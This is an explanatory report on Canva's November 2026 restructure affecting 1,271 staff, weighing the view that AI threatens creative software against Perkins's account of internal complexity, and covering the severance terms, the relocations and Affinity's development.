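# Canva's November 2026 job cuts and what the creative industry made of them

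## What Canva announced in November 2026

Canva is an Australian company that makes online design software. In November 2026 its chief executive, Melanie Perkins, announced a restructure affecting 1,271 people, or 22% of the staff. Some of them will lose their jobs, some will change roles, and Canva will ask others to move to another city. The company had grown quickly for most of its 13 years, so the news drew wide attention. Some people in the creative industry took it as a warning for everyone who sells creative software, while others saw it as a correction specific to Canva.

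### The company before the cuts

Perkins founded Canva in 2013 with her husband, Cliff Obrecht, and Cameron Adams. More than 100 investors turned her down first, according to Hinchliffe's (2026) Fortune article, *Canva's AI reckoning is forcing Melanie Perkins to rethink the company*. Professional design programs took a long time to learn. Canva offered templates and a simple editor in a web browser, so a teacher or shop owner could make a poster, slide deck or social media post without training. Hinchliffe credits part of the growth to timing, since social media and video were giving many more people a reason to make such things. Canva turned a profit after five years, which is early for a start-up growing that fast.

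Anyone can make designs with a free Canva account. Paid plans for individuals and teams add more templates, stock images and editing tools, ways to keep a company's logos and colours consistent, and more use of the AI features. Canva also owns Affinity, a free professional program for vector design, photo editing and page layout, with AI features sold separately.

By April 2026 Canva had more than 250 million monthly users, over 31 million paying subscribers and US$4 billion in annualised revenue (recent income scaled up to a full year), according to Capital Brief's *Canva’s head of design departs a week after Canva AI 2.0 release*. Roughly one user in eight was paying. If all the revenue had come from subscriptions, each subscriber would have paid an average of about US$130 a year.

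Canva is still a private company. In April, Fortune (2026) reported that its most recent valuation was US$42 billion, set when employees sold shares in 2025. At the time of the report, investors were selling shares in software-as-a-service companies (which provide software over the internet, usually by subscription) because they feared AI would undercut these businesses. Obrecht told the magazine that Canva had "fortunately avoided" the damage, and that it would have to disrupt itself or someone else would.

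Canva announced Canva AI 2.0 the same month. Users describe what they want in conversation, and the system produces a design in layers rather than one flat picture, so they can move or rewrite each element afterwards. It can also carry out longer jobs such as web research, scheduling and coding. Canva called it the biggest change to the product since 2013, and Obrecht described the two years of rebuilding behind it as a transformation of the company's identity.

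### The note to staff

Perkins announced the restructure in a long note to employees, which Canva also published on its website. The fullest account is *Canva cuts jobs in major restructure affecting 1,200 staff* (2026) in Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine. Perkins called 2026 the company's "hardest year yet" and wrote that growth had slowed for the first time in a decade. Even after a downgrade in August, Canva was still forecasting that revenue would rise 20% over the year. But Perkins wrote that she had spent months on the problem, had considered a wide range of alternatives, and had concluded that "small changes won’t be enough". She said Canva needed to "refound" itself by going back to small teams with the freedom to make their own decisions.

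In her note, Perkins wrote that "new technology" was changing what people can create and what they expect from the products they use, but she did not name generative AI, which produces text, images, video or code from a request in ordinary language. Greenwood (2026) points out in *Canva exit package praised as tech company announces layoffs*, a report for Newsweek, that Perkins also did not write that AI would do the work of the people leaving. Information Age adds, without naming a source, that AI tools are changing the skills Canva wants and how it builds its teams. That is plausible and fits the changes Perkins described, but it is weaker evidence than her own words.

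Reports date the announcement to either 3 or 4 November, and both dates are right because of the time difference between Australia and the United States. Information Age had its story online at 10:03 am Sydney time on Wednesday 4 November, when it was 6:03 pm on Tuesday in New York. Greenwood, writing for an American magazine, gives the date as Tuesday 3 November. Human Resources Director's *Canva job cuts affect 1,271 roles in first redundancy round* (2026), in the trade magazine's American edition, is dated 3 November, but in it Perkins tells staff about the cuts "today (4 November)".

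### The three changes

The first change merges three groups, Product, Growth and Platform, into a single Product Org. In most software companies, a product group builds the features customers see, a growth group works on getting people to sign up and pay, and a platform group maintains the shared systems underneath. This split gives each group a clear job, but one improvement, such as a new way to share a design, may need work and agreement from all three. Perkins wrote that Canva had tried "many ways" to reduce this kind of complexity in recent years, and that she wanted people to spend more time building and less time finding their way around the organisation.

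Canva is also removing layers of management and folding narrow specialist roles into broader ones, for much the same reasons as the merger. When responsibilities overlap, two teams can each hold part of a decision, and when there are many layers of management, the decision has to pass up and down through them before anyone acts. Perkins wants a team to own a piece of the product from beginning to end. This part of the plan affects jobs most directly, because a company that combines overlapping roles usually needs fewer people. It also accounts for some of the affected staff who will stay, since a specialist may remain at Canva in a different job.

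The third change is to where staff work. Canva has people in 37 countries, and Perkins wrote that the spread had brought talent but had also "made it harder to bring the right people together". Sydney will become the main base for more of the product teams and for some other roles, and Canva will ask some staff to move. The Straits Times' *Canva announces layoffs, job changes for about 22% of workforce* (2026), a Bloomberg report, mentions "central hubs" in the plural, so some of the moves may be to other places. From January 2027 Canva will also expect most hybrid workers to come in to their local office two to three days a week. This rule affects far more people than the restructure does, and those whose only change is a commute are not in any of the three groups that make up the 1,271.

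### What the figure of 1,271 covers

The affected staff fall into three groups: those who will lose their jobs, those whose roles will change, and those Canva will ask to relocate. Perkins gave only a combined total. When Information Age asked how many would lose their jobs, Canva would not confirm a number. Greenwood found no official breakdown by job title, department or country.

The common claim that Canva laid off 22% of its workforce goes further than the announcement. Even careful reports come close to this claim. Hinchliffe writes that Canva "laid off or asked to relocate" about 1,200 people, which leaves out those who stay in a different role. The share who leave could be well below 22%. If half of the affected staff left, Canva would lose about 635 people, or 11% of its workforce; if nine in ten left, it would lose about 1,140, or close to 20%. These figures are only illustrations,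 and nothing in the note favours one over the other.

Canva itself may not have been able to give a final number on the day. Perkins described relocation as a big decision for those "being asked to consider it", which suggests that people can refuse, and some of those who do may end up leaving. According to *‘The hardest moment in our thirteen-year history’* (Stan, 2026), a report for the technology site The Next Web, the timing of talks with affected staff will vary with local rules. In many countries, an employer must consult staff before it can settle on redundancies.

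If 1,271 people are 22% of the staff, Canva employed about 5,800. Because 22% is rounded, the total could be anywhere from about 5,650 to about 5,910. Capital Brief gave a much lower figure, about 5,000, earlier in the year. That figure cannot have been exact in November, since 1,271 is 25% of 5,000. Capital Brief may have rounded down, Canva may have kept hiring, or the two counts may treat contractors differently.

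That earlier figure comes from an episode that showed how nervous staff already were. Obrecht had posted an internal message noting that Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, had put out 73 releases in 52 days. He attached a screenshot that put its headcount at roughly 2,300 to 2,500, about half of Canva's. The message came down within hours after staff objected, but worried employees were already discussing it on Blind, an anonymous forum for workers. Perkins wrote to reassure them that things were going well, and a spokesperson said Canva had no plans for layoffs.

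Canva had cut jobs before the November restructure, though several reports call it the company's first round of job cuts. Information Age reports that Canva laid off most of its technical writers, who write instructions and help pages, in 2025, and that it reportedly cut more than 30 finance roles earlier in 2026. Hinchliffe writes more accurately that Canva had until then avoided a reduction "of this scale".

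### What departing staff receive

Canva told affected staff to expect a calendar invitation to an optional individual meeting with a senior leader in their area. Those leaving kept their work email and Slack accounts until the end of that week. Perkins set an all-staff meeting for 10 November to answer questions about the changes.

Everyone who leaves will get at least six months' salary, whatever country they work in. Any redundancy pay required by local law counts towards the six months. The package is far more than the legal minimum for newer employees in countries with weak protections, but the difference will be smaller for long-serving employees in countries with generous rules.

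Canva will also continue healthcare cover for 12 months. Greenwood presents this as a benefit for all departing workers, but Human Resources Director, relying on The Sydney Morning Herald, says it applies only where Canva already provides such cover. The benefit is worth most in countries such as the United States, where many people get health insurance through an employer. Departing workers and their family members can also use a counselling and support service for the same 12 months.

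Technology companies often pay staff partly in shares that they earn over several years, with a "cliff" at the first anniversary. Anyone who leaves before then gets none. Canva is removing the cliff for employees it lets go, so those who have worked there for less than a year will still get shares.

Departing staff can keep their company MacBooks, and they get career coaching, interview practice and a year of LinkedIn Premium. Canva has assigned some of its recruiters to help them with their résumés, and it will give investors and other companies a directory of former employees who choose to be listed.

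The package drew a good deal of praise, and its most unusual item is the Canva Collective Fund. Former staff can apply for grants of US$10,000 to start a business or run a project that benefits their local community. The grants are not automatic, and Canva will take no stake in what recipients build.

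## The view that the cuts are a warning for creative software

Joe Foley argued in *Canva's mass layoffs are a warning sign for creative tech*, published by the online design magazine Creative Bloq on 4 November 2026, that the cuts are a warning for creative software as a whole. This includes programs for making images, layouts, video and other designs, such as Canva, Figma and Adobe's Photoshop and Illustrator. Canva and Adobe have both put a lot of generative AI into their products, and Foley thinks the same technology is now giving their customers less reason to pay for those products.

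### Foley's argument

Foley writes that illustrators and graphic designers have watched more and more businesses settle for AI images in their branding and marketing, and that many of them blame Canva and Adobe for pushing AI tools so hard. Foley sees the restructure as "another side of the story", in which the companies that drove the change are also vulnerable to it.

Foley describes two ways a design company can lose customers to AI. Customers can ask a chatbot for the finished poster or logo without opening a design program, or someone can use AI to build a replacement for the program. He points to an open-source alternative to Adobe's software that is "vibe-coded", meaning AI wrote the code from instructions in ordinary language. He says it works "to an extent", and he expects both routes to get easier. The fear that AI will make specialised software redundant is nicknamed the "SaaS-pocalypse".

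Foley thinks Canva and Adobe are adding AI features less for growth than as part of a "desperate fight for survival" that they may lose. He quotes Perkins's warning to staff that "success in our first chapter doesn’t guarantee success in the next".

An example can fill in the reasoning behind this view. Suppose a general AI tool can already make a passable flyer. A design company that leaves AI out of its product will lose the customers who want a flyer quickly. If it adds AI, it keeps those customers for now, but they get used to describing a design instead of making one, which they can do as easily in a chatbot as in Canva. The templates and the editor become a weaker reason to subscribe, so the company can end up worse off even if each of its choices was sensible.

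Canva had hundreds of millions of users and a product that people liked, and it rebuilt that product around AI early in 2026. On this view, if its growth slowed anyway, companies with fewer users and less money have reason to worry.

### How much of the argument is established

Most of the facts Foley reports are accurate. The restructure and the slowdown are both in Perkins's note, and Canva has done a lot to spread AI. In September, Fortune (2026) cited a March ranking by the venture capital firm a16z that placed Canva third among the most-used AI products on the web and fourth among mobile apps. That ranking may include people who use Canva without its AI features.

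Foley presents designers' resentment as something his readers already know about, and gives no figures for it. He returned to the subject on 20 November in *Design software Canva's latest advance is an 'AI off' switch* (Foley, 2026), where he welcomed the switch as a sign that someone had finally "recognised the backlash". A company has little reason to offer such a switch unless a fair number of its users want one.

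The phrase "mass layoffs" in the headline of the 4 November article goes further than the published figures, because Canva has not said how many of the affected staff will lose their jobs. In the text, Foley writes more carefully that Canva plans to "eliminate or relocate" more than 1,200 jobs. Hale (2026) also used safer wording in *Canva reveals major restructuring potentially affecting over a thousand jobs*, published the same day by TechRadar, which has the same publisher as Creative Bloq. The headline may still prove accurate, but Foley's argument does not depend on the number of layoffs, because slower growth would be just as worrying if Canva had relocated all the affected staff.

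Foley's central claim is that the spread of AI is hurting the companies that helped to spread it. His evidence is mostly that Canva's growth slowed after AI tools got better. Perkins comes close to agreeing with him when she writes in her note that new technology is changing what people expect from the products they use. But customers could want more from Canva without leaving it. Better evidence would be a survey of people who cancelled, or a fall in new sign-ups among the people who use chatbots most.

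The vibe-coded program is fairly weak evidence of a threat to Canva. It shows that people can now build such a program, but not that many customers have switched to it. It also threatens Adobe more than Canva, because Adobe could lose subscribers to a free copy of a program it rents out by the month, whereas Canva already gives away its basic editor and Affinity. The bigger threat to Canva is people asking a chatbot to make a poster for them.

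Foley also blames Canva and Adobe for making AI image generation so common. They certainly helped, but people could also get AI images from chatbots and dedicated image generators, which would have spread regardless of what Canva did. This weakens the irony in Foley's account, in which the companies are hurt by something they caused. It doesn't weaken the warning, because a design company can lose customers to AI whether or not it helped make AI popular.

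His claim about motive has better support, from Canva's own executives. Obrecht had said in April that Canva must disrupt itself or be disrupted. In the deleted message about Anthropic's pace of releases, he told staff more bluntly that Canva was "not going to be competitive" if they did not work "at this velocity", according to Capital Brief's *‘This is a new bar’*. He wrote this months before the cuts, so he was not trying to justify them. But founders of fast-growing companies often talk like this to keep staff working quickly. Canva was also expecting strong growth, forecasting 30% for 2026 until it lowered the figure to 20% in August, according to the Australian Financial Review figures that Stan cites. Canva could easily have built its AI features both to grow and to protect itself.

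Foley gives two reasons for predicting that Canva and Adobe may lose the fight. The first is that Adobe's share price has fallen by about 25% in a year despite its investment in AI. That reflects what investors expect and is only indirect evidence of what customers are doing. The second is that even OpenAI and Anthropic may struggle to make a profit, because Chinese rivals sell similar technology for less. This is not clearly bad for Canva. Cheaper models would reduce what Canva pays to run its AI features, though they would also make it cheaper for customers to manage without Canva.

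Foley writes only that the companies "might not" win, and he sets no date, so almost any outcome would fit his prediction. A fall in the number of paying subscribers would be a fairer test. Canva was still forecasting growth in November, so Foley would be right only if things got much worse after he wrote.

### Other commentators who saw a warning

Several other writers connected the cuts to AI in the same few days. A Bloomberg report in The Straits Times described the changes at Canva as part of a "broader upheaval across the software industry", extending the warning beyond design software. Bloomberg said AI was causing the upheaval by letting people do more without specialist programs, which is also Foley's point, and by letting companies operate with fewer workers. The second reason has nothing to do with Canva's product, and a company could cut jobs for that reason alone without having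 lost any customers.

Information Age wrote that Canva, like many other software-as-a-service companies, faces disruption from free AI tools that do jobs people once needed dedicated software for. These tools are awkward competitors for Canva, which won much of its own audience by being free and easy to use. Information Age also headed part of its report "Avoiding the AI elephant in the room", because Perkins had not named generative AI in her note. That omission is poor evidence of what caused the slowdown, since a chief executive might leave AI out to avoid admitting that it was the cause, or because she thought the company's structure was the bigger problem.

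The Information's *Canva Lays Off Workers After AI Rollout Problems* emphasized how Canva had introduced its AI features. If the rollout was the problem, Canva may have made mistakes that other design companies could avoid, and the lesson for the industry would be narrower than the one Foley drew. John (2026) had already reported in September, in Creative Bloq's *Why Canva hit the brakes on its new AI features*, that the company had slowed its rollout. In that article, Canva co-founder Cameron Adams advised other brands to look beyond the biggest AI models. These models, known as frontier models, are among the most capable available, and companies usually rent them and pay according to use.

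Mack Chan gave the most complete account of how AI could have led to the cuts. In *Canva 驚傳首次大裁員！生成式 AI 到底是幫手還是對手？* (2026), posted on a Taiwanese forum for IT workers, he asks whether generative AI is Canva's helper or its rival. He argues that Canva could challenge Adobe because its templates let untrained people make designs. Image generators such as Midjourney, DALL-E and Flux then required even less skill, since a user could type a sentence and get a whole poster. To keep up, Canva added many AI tools that cost far more to run than ordinary editing, and it could not pass the full cost on to paying members because so many of its users pay nothing.

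Chan also thinks that slower growth and a lower valuation put pressure on Canva as it prepared to sell shares to the public, and that managers cut staff to bring costs down. The share sale is plausible, since Obrecht told Bloomberg in November 2025 that a listing was "probably imminent in the next couple of years", as Fortune reported in April. The rest is Chan's inference. His post is one person's opinion and his figures are second-hand. He probably overstates how completely a single sentence can replace a design program, because someone who needs the same poster every year with a new date and a new sponsor's logo still has some use for an editor.

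These writers relied mostly on the same two sources, Perkins's note and the August downgrade. Many of them saw a warning, which suggests that it is a natural reading of the cuts, but their views are not independent evidence for it.

### High costs and lost customers

Hinchliffe wrote that Canva had suffered a "double-whammy" because users now demand AI features that are expensive to provide, and can also make images with other AI tools instead. The first problem raises Canva's costs, while the second could reduce demand for its product.

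The first problem is cost. Canva spends next to nothing when someone moves a picture around in a template. When someone asks its AI to make the whole design, Canva has to pay for the computing and, if it rents the model, a fee to the company that built it. A subscriber pays the same price whether they make five requests in a month or use their full allowance, and free users bring in no subscription money. An AI feature can therefore become a bigger financial problem as it becomes more popular. Fortune wrote in September that Canva had struggled to keep its AI costs manageable.

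The second problem is substitution, where customers use a general AI tool for work they once did in a design program. This reduces Canva's revenue rather than raising its costs. A small business owner who used to make her menus in Canva asks a chatbot for them instead, and eventually cancels her subscription or never buys one.

Higher AI costs reduce profit, while substitution reduces sign-ups and revenue. Perkins described slower growth, and expensive AI cannot slow revenue growth by itself. It could do so indirectly if, for example, Canva held back its new AI features to save money and so gave people less reason to upgrade. The slower rollout that John reported would fit that explanation, but it would also fit a company that was fixing faults.

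Among other software companies, the cost problem is more widespread than substitution but less dangerous. Any company that adds rented AI to a fixed-price subscription can face it, even an accounting software maker whose customers aren't thinking of leaving. The company can respond by using cheaper models, tightening limits or raising prices. Substitution mainly threatens companies whose customers only want the finished result, like the many Canva customers who wanted a poster and had no particular wish to use design software.

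Foley warns that customers may replace creative software with chatbots. If the cost of AI were Canva's only problem, the lesson for the industry would be to price AI features more carefully, and few people would call that a fight for survival. Competition from chatbots makes those costs harder to control, because if Canva limits how often people can use its AI, or charges more for it, some customers will try a chatbot instead.

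## The view that Canva is correcting its own course

Perkins says Canva had grown so complicated that staff spent too much of their time "navigating how work gets done", and that it needs to work like a young company again. If she is right, much of the trouble came from within Canva and the company can fix it, so other creative software companies have less reason to worry.

### How a growing company slows down

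Canva grew from 1,000 employees to 4,000 in about three years (Fortune, 2023), an average of nearly 60% a year, and had about 5,800 by November 2026. A staff of 1,000 has roughly 500,000 possible pairs of colleagues, and a staff of 4,000 has about 8 million. As a company grows, it takes steps that usually make sense at the time. It splits its staff into groups and adds managers to coordinate them, because nobody can keep up with thousands of colleagues. It also hires specialists, because it now has enough work to keep one person busy with a single part of the product.

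An improvement can take much longer when it needs several groups. Suppose Canva wants to let free users try a paid editing tool once before it asks them to subscribe. The product group has to change the editor, the growth group has to design the offer, and the platform group has to adjust the system that records who has paid. Each group needs two days for its part but has three weeks of other work to finish first. If they work one after another, six days of work takes about ten weeks. Even if everyone worked twice as fast on this task, Canva would save three days. A single team that could do all three parts would wait once and finish in a little over four weeks. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why a chief executive might reorganise a company instead of asking people to work harder.

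Management layers add to the delay when groups disagree. The growth group may want the offer to appear as soon as someone opens the editor, while the product group thinks this will annoy people. Neither can overrule the other, so the question goes up until it reaches a manager responsible for both. If each manager takes up such questions at a weekly meeting, a question that passes through three layers can take three weeks to settle, and whoever decides may have heard only a summary. Perkins wrote that Canva was "collapsing layers to broaden ownership", so that teams could settle more of these questions themselves.

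Narrow roles cause a similar problem. If only two people know how to change the payment screen, everyone else has to wait for them. People with broader roles can cover for each other, but they will do some jobs more slowly or less well than a specialist. Canva is accepting that risk in a product so widely used that a mistake in payments or printing can affect many people.

### How well the diagnosis fits the slowdown

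Perkins knows far better than outside commentators how long it takes Canva to change its product. She has also run the company from the start, so when she criticises its structure she is criticising her own decisions. But she has a reason to emphasise the structure, because she can change it and cannot stop people from using chatbots. Canva could settle much of the doubt by publishing how long a typical improvement took in 2021 and takes now.

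Canva's structure may have become steadily more awkward since 2023, but that alone doesn't explain why growth slowed when it did. The company already had 4,000 employees that year, and until August 2026 it was still forecasting 30% growth for 2026. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in Fortune that Canva lowered the forecast after AI features proved unexpectedly expensive and the company slowed their rollout. Canva would have had to pay those costs however it arranged its teams.

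The structure may still have increased the costs. When one group designs an AI feature, another promotes it and a third runs the systems behind it, the designers may not learn how much it costs to run until millions of people are using it. A team responsible for all three jobs would have more reason to check the cost per task before release. This is only a possibility, but it would reconcile what Perkins wrote in November with what Canva was dealing with in August.

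Perkins concluded that Canva needed a bigger change because its earlier attempts to reduce complexity had not been enough. A sceptic could conclude instead that reorganising does not solve the problem, or that complexity was never the main problem.

An anonymous employee described a different problem in Glassdoor's *Look at the number of people leaving* (2026), a one-star review posted in January. The reviewer complained that Canva rarely replaced people who left, that teams shrank, and that roles grew without a change in title or pay. One review is weak evidence about a company of this size, but the complaint points to a risk in the new plan, since a broader role can give someone more freedom or simply more work.

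### Praise for the note and the leaving terms

Hinchliffe, who had profiled Perkins for a Fortune cover in 2022, warmly defended her as a deliberate thinker who does not make rash moves, and said the emotion in the note was real. She especially valued its account of where Canva had gone off course, and wrote that "more companies should be so honest when things go off track."

Perkins was more open than many chief executives. Few would say publicly that their company needs to start again while it is still forecasting 20% growth. But she did not say how many people would lose their jobs, which is probably what many of her staff most wanted to know.

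Hinchliffe mainly defended the way Perkins explained the cuts and treated the people leaving. In the same article, she blamed the slowdown on expensive AI features and competition from other AI tools rather than on management layers, so one of Perkins's strongest supporters accepts much of Foley's warning.

She also reported that Perkins was winning praise across LinkedIn for her candour and for the terms offered to departing staff. LinkedIn users have good reasons to be kind, because they post under their own names where employers and clients can see them, and some may hope to work for Canva or with its former staff. Anonymous sites such as Blind and Glassdoor make it easier to complain, so neither kind of site gives a fair sample of opinion.

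Praise for the package is little evidence that Perkins has found the right problem. The package does suggest that she was not after a quick saving, since everyone who leaves gets at least six months' salary and Canva will save little on their pay in that time. The plan makes more sense as an attempt to change how the company works, or to lower its costs over several years.

Some of Canva's investors greatly admire its founders. Rick Baker is a partner at Blackbird, Canva's largest venture capital backer. In *The same mission. A different mountain*, Baker (2026) recalled backing Perkins after a conversation on a riverbank in Perth and wrote that the most interesting chapter was still ahead. He published the piece in April, more than six months before the restructure, so it cannot count as support for the restructure. In August, Blackbird cut its valuation of Canva by 17%, according to Human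 Resources Director.

### Obrecht's message and the assurance about layoffs

Canva's leaders were worried about speed well before November. In the Slack message he later deleted, Obrecht linked to a viral post about Anthropic's releases and told staff that this pace was "the new bar". Capital Brief reported that staff took his comparison of the two companies' headcounts to mean that half of them could do the same job and that cuts could follow.

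Obrecht probably sent the message in late March or early April 2026. The post covered 52 days of releases, which Capital Brief places between February and March. A 52-day period that began in February cannot have ended before 24 March, and people rarely share a viral post long after it appears. The message would therefore have come about seven months before the restructure and more than four months before Canva lowered its growth forecast.

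The comparison with Anthropic was rough. A count of releases gives a small update the same weight as a major new product, and Obrecht took the headcount from a Google search. Canva also has to maintain templates, stock images and an editor for a very large number of people, most of whom pay nothing. Still, the message is evidence that he worried Canva was too slow compared with an AI company.

Canva's subsequent assurance that it had no plans for layoffs may have been true when the spokesperson gave it. Perkins wrote in November that she had spent months thinking about the next chapter, but that does not show she was planning cuts in the spring. According to Capital Brief's *As AI layoffs ravage tech, Cliff Obrecht explains what it takes*, Obrecht told an audience at Sunrise, a Blackbird event, that headcount growth would fall to 5% from 50% in earlier years. At Canva's size, 5% growth would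 still add roughly 250 to 300 people a year. He also said Canva was now grading its engineers' skill with AI on a seven-level scale.

Staff had heard similar assurances before. Burton and Confino (2023) reported in *The $26 billion design startup Canva refuses to conduct layoffs* that Jennie Rogerson, Canva's global head of people, had said the company had no plans to lay anyone off. Canva was then moving employees into new roles instead. It also denied that it would cut jobs at Leonardo.AI, a start-up it bought in 2024, after The Australian reported that many staff there expected to be laid off. In Capital Brief's *Canva rules out job cuts as part of Leonardo AI integration*, the company described the changes as a faster version of a merger it had already planned.

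When a company says it has no plans for layoffs, employees tend to hear a promise. If its circumstances change and it cuts jobs, they trust its next assurance less, even if the original statement was honest. Trust had already suffered in 2025, when Canva laid off most of its technical writers. People Matters, a human resources publication, wrote that many employees felt betrayed because they had adopted AI at management's request. Phil Sim, who runs a public relations firm, told the publication that "honesty and transparency are the very least that everyone can expect". People on Perkins's new teams will need to speak openly about what is going wrong, and they may be less willing to do that if they fear for their jobs.

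### Relocation and office days

The plan to bring more product teams to Sydney fits Perkins's diagnosis. In November, 9 am in London is 8 pm in Sydney, so colleagues in the two cities share no normal working hours. A designer in Sydney who needs an answer from an engineer in London may have to wait until the next day. A few rounds of questions can take a week, whereas two people in the same building can settle them in an afternoon.

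Relocation benefits the company but is very hard on some of the people it asks to move. They may have a partner with a job, children at school or parents who need care. Perkins promised "comprehensive support", but help with moving costs does little for someone whose family cannot leave. Canva may also lose experienced people it wanted to keep, since those most likely to find another job locally can most easily refuse.

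The request also reverses Canva's approach in 2023. That year it opened offices in Austin, London and Melbourne, bringing its total to eight, and Fortune reported that the company had decided not to order most workers back to the office. Some staff may have chosen where to live on that basis.

The office rule will do less than relocation to bring teams together. It requires hybrid staff to attend their local office, where they may spend the day on video calls if their teammates are elsewhere. It will help most in Sydney, once more of the product teams are there. The rule will change very little for some people. A Canva advert on Blackbird's jobs site for an operations role in Sydney already specified at least two to three office days a week.

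The first news reports give little evidence of how affected staff feel about any of this. Bloomberg's report in The Straits Times, the article in Human Resources Director and Xinhua's *Australian design company Canva restructure to impact 22 pct of workforce* (2026) quote Perkins at length, but none quotes a union or anyone Canva had asked to move. All three came out within about a day of the announcement, when many people were still waiting for their individual meetings.

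### Two earlier departures

Canva's chief technology officer and its head of design both left earlier in 2026. The head of design left a week after the release of Canva AI 2.0. Senior people leave companies for many reasons, and some of those at Canva could afford to go, so the timing alone does not show a link with the problems Perkins described in November.

Capital Brief points to Canva's share sales for staff, including one worth US$1.5 billion in April 2024. Employees of a private company often have much of their wealth in shares they cannot easily sell, which encourages them to stay until the company lists on a stock exchange. Once they have sold some, they have less reason to wait. We cannot tell from this why either executive left, but early leaders could have left even if Canva had been running smoothly. Perkins now has to reorganise the company without two people who knew its product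 well.

### Slow teams and fast competitors

Perkins's explanation and Foley's warning are mostly compatible. Foley discusses why customers may have less reason to pay for Canva, and Perkins explains why Canva has been slow to improve what it offers. Obrecht had connected the two in the spring, when he told staff that Canva had to match an AI company's pace to stay competitive.

The connection also helps explain the timing. A ten-week delay does little harm when every rival is as slow, but much more when AI companies release something new almost every day and customers quickly come to expect the same from Canva. The layers and handovers could therefore have existed for years and become a serious problem only in 2026. According to Xinhua, the Australian Broadcasting Corporation reported that the restructure would prepare Canva to build AI products. This suggests that Perkins is reorganising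 the company partly in response to AI.

The two views differ on how much Canva can achieve by moving faster. If customers are leaving because its AI features are late or limited, small teams that release better ones sooner should win some of them back. But if customers would rather ask a chatbot for a finished poster, those teams may end up improving an editor that fewer people want to use.

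## What designers and users want, and what Canva is building

Professional designers are among the customers least likely to accept a poster made by a chatbot, because they usually want control over every part of it. Canva spent much of 2026 trying to win them over with Affinity. It also kept adding AI tools that many of them resent, but about two weeks after announcing the cuts, it let them hide most of those tools.

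### What people said about the cuts

Few designers or Canva customers seem to have commented on the cuts under their own names, and such comments are hard to find on Reddit, Hacker News or the Affinity forum. On the technology news forum Slashdot, *Canva To Cut Or Relocate 22% of Global Workforce* (2026) listed only one comment, though more may have followed. LinkedIn probably has more, since Hinchliffe saw much praise for Perkins there. The statements on record come from a few people, some of them journalists or people outside design, so they can't show what designers in general think.

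Foley thinks Canva may be fighting for its survival, but he wrote in Creative Bloq that it was handling the layoffs in the "classiest way possible". He also pointed out that some of the people leaving helped to build the platform. Greenwood quotes Jasveer Singh, co-founder and chief executive of KnotDating, who called Canva's approach "a master-class". Singh was judging Canva as an employer, but people who use its software every day might also want to know who will fix the bugs.

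Foley says illustrators and designers blame Canva and Adobe for spreading "AI slop", a common insult for low-quality, careless AI content, but he doesn't name any of them. Their complaint, such as losing a client to AI images in 2025, also predates the restructure and doesn't depend on whether Canva employs 5,800 people or 4,800.

Affinity users were already worried about its future before the cuts. Creative Bloq's *Affinity for iPad just made the free Adobe alternative even more complete* recalls that when Canva made the program free in 2025, people looked for a catch, and some suspected it would rarely get upgrades. In *Affinity und unabhängige Alternativen*, the German blogger Olma (2026) listed six other apps, including Procreate and Linearity Curve, for iPad owners who want more independence. He published the list on 2 November, so he was responding to Affinity's new iPad app, not the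 job cuts.

The restructure gives these users a new reason to worry, because they can't tell whether Affinity's developers are among the affected staff. The Straits Times reports that the changes include fewer niche roles, and professional software needs people with niche knowledge, such as how to process photos from a particular camera or prepare colours for a printing press. If Canva loses those people, Affinity could get worse while remaining free.

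### How Canva earns money from a free program

Affinity used to be three programs that Serif sold for a one-time payment as alternatives to Photoshop, Illustrator and InDesign. *Canva Is Using Adobe's Own Playbook to Destroy Them*, published in the designer's newsletter Marketing by Design the week Affinity became free, explains that many independent designers chose the software because it did nearly as much as Adobe's programs without the rising subscription costs. Canva bought Serif in 2024 and combined the three programs into one the following year.

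Canva now charges for the AI instead. The web designer Harper (2026) notes in *Canva Just Turned Affinity Into Adobe’s Biggest Free Problem* that the core program is free for individuals, while the Canva AI features inside it require a premium Canva plan. This pricing most benefits designers with no interest in AI, who can use everything else without paying and are the most likely to dislike what Canva is doing with AI.

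Canva can also earn money from the people a designer works with. In September it launched ProSuite, which connects Affinity with three other programs it owns: Cavalry for animation, Flourish for charts and Leonardo for AI images. Designers do the skilled work in these programs, and their colleagues then share and adapt it in Canva. Harper describes a planned feature that will let an animator lock a scene but leave the text editable, so a marketing team can change "Summer sale" to "Autumn sale" without going back to the animator.

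Suppose a retailer has one designer and 20 marketing staff. The designer uses Affinity for free, but the marketing staff need paid Canva accounts to edit her work. Canva sells 20 subscriptions partly because she chose its free program, even if she never uses the AI.

Canva therefore has little reason to start charging for Affinity itself. Charging would bring in some money from designers but could send them back to Adobe, and their colleagues might follow. Users have more reason to fear that the most useful new features will go into the paid plan. They also have less influence than before. When Serif owned Affinity, customers could support it by buying it, but its budget now depends on how much it helps the rest of Canva, where growth has slowed.

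Leaving has also become a little harder. Olma notes that the old iPad apps are still free to download but don't get updates. According to Creative Bloq, they can't use the new program's .af file format. A designer who saves a year of work in that format can't simply go back to the old apps if she dislikes what Canva does next.

### What Affinity gained in 2026

Canva has so far kept developing the free Affinity, despite the suspicion that it would stop. May (2026), in *Affinity 3.3 shows that Canva is serious about taking on Adobe*, lists three main additions in the September update: a blend tool, a scripting studio and an overhaul of how the program handles RAW files. A blend tool creates the steps between two shapes, for example gradually turning a circle into a star. Scripting lets users write short programs for repetitive jobs, such as renaming 300 layers. RAW files hold unprocessed data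 from a camera's sensor, which gives photographers more room to correct light and colour.

Affinity can also open InDesign documents now. *Our favourite free graphics suite gets supercharged* (Udinmwen, 2026) counts this among the main upgrades. Specifically, Harper writes that Affinity imports IDML, a format InDesign uses for exchanging documents, as well as Photoshop and Illustrator files, and promises to keep their layers and structure. This may matter more to professionals than any new tool, because a magazine designer with ten years of InDesign layouts can't switch to a program that won't open them.

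None of this requires generative AI, although the same update added AI features. One of them, Scene Decomposition, appears to split a photo into separate layers. A picture published with May's article shows a coastal town with the fishing boats, the crowd on the beach and a domed church each on their own layer. That would save a designer a lot of tedious cutting out while leaving the creative decisions to her.

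The iPad app filled what Creative Bloq called the last major gap for many users. It brings most of the desktop program to a touch screen and uses the same file format, so users can start a drawing on an iPad and finish it on a desktop without converting the file. It responds to the pressure and tilt of an Apple Pencil. It also has a studio for freehand sketching and can turn sketches into vector art, which stays sharp at any size.

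Creative Bloq reported on the app on 2 November, two days before news of the cuts broke in Australia. The app offers only limited reassurance about Affinity's future, because an app of this size takes many months to build and so reflects decisions Canva made well before the restructure. Releases in the second half of 2027 will be better evidence, because the reorganised teams will have planned and built most of them.

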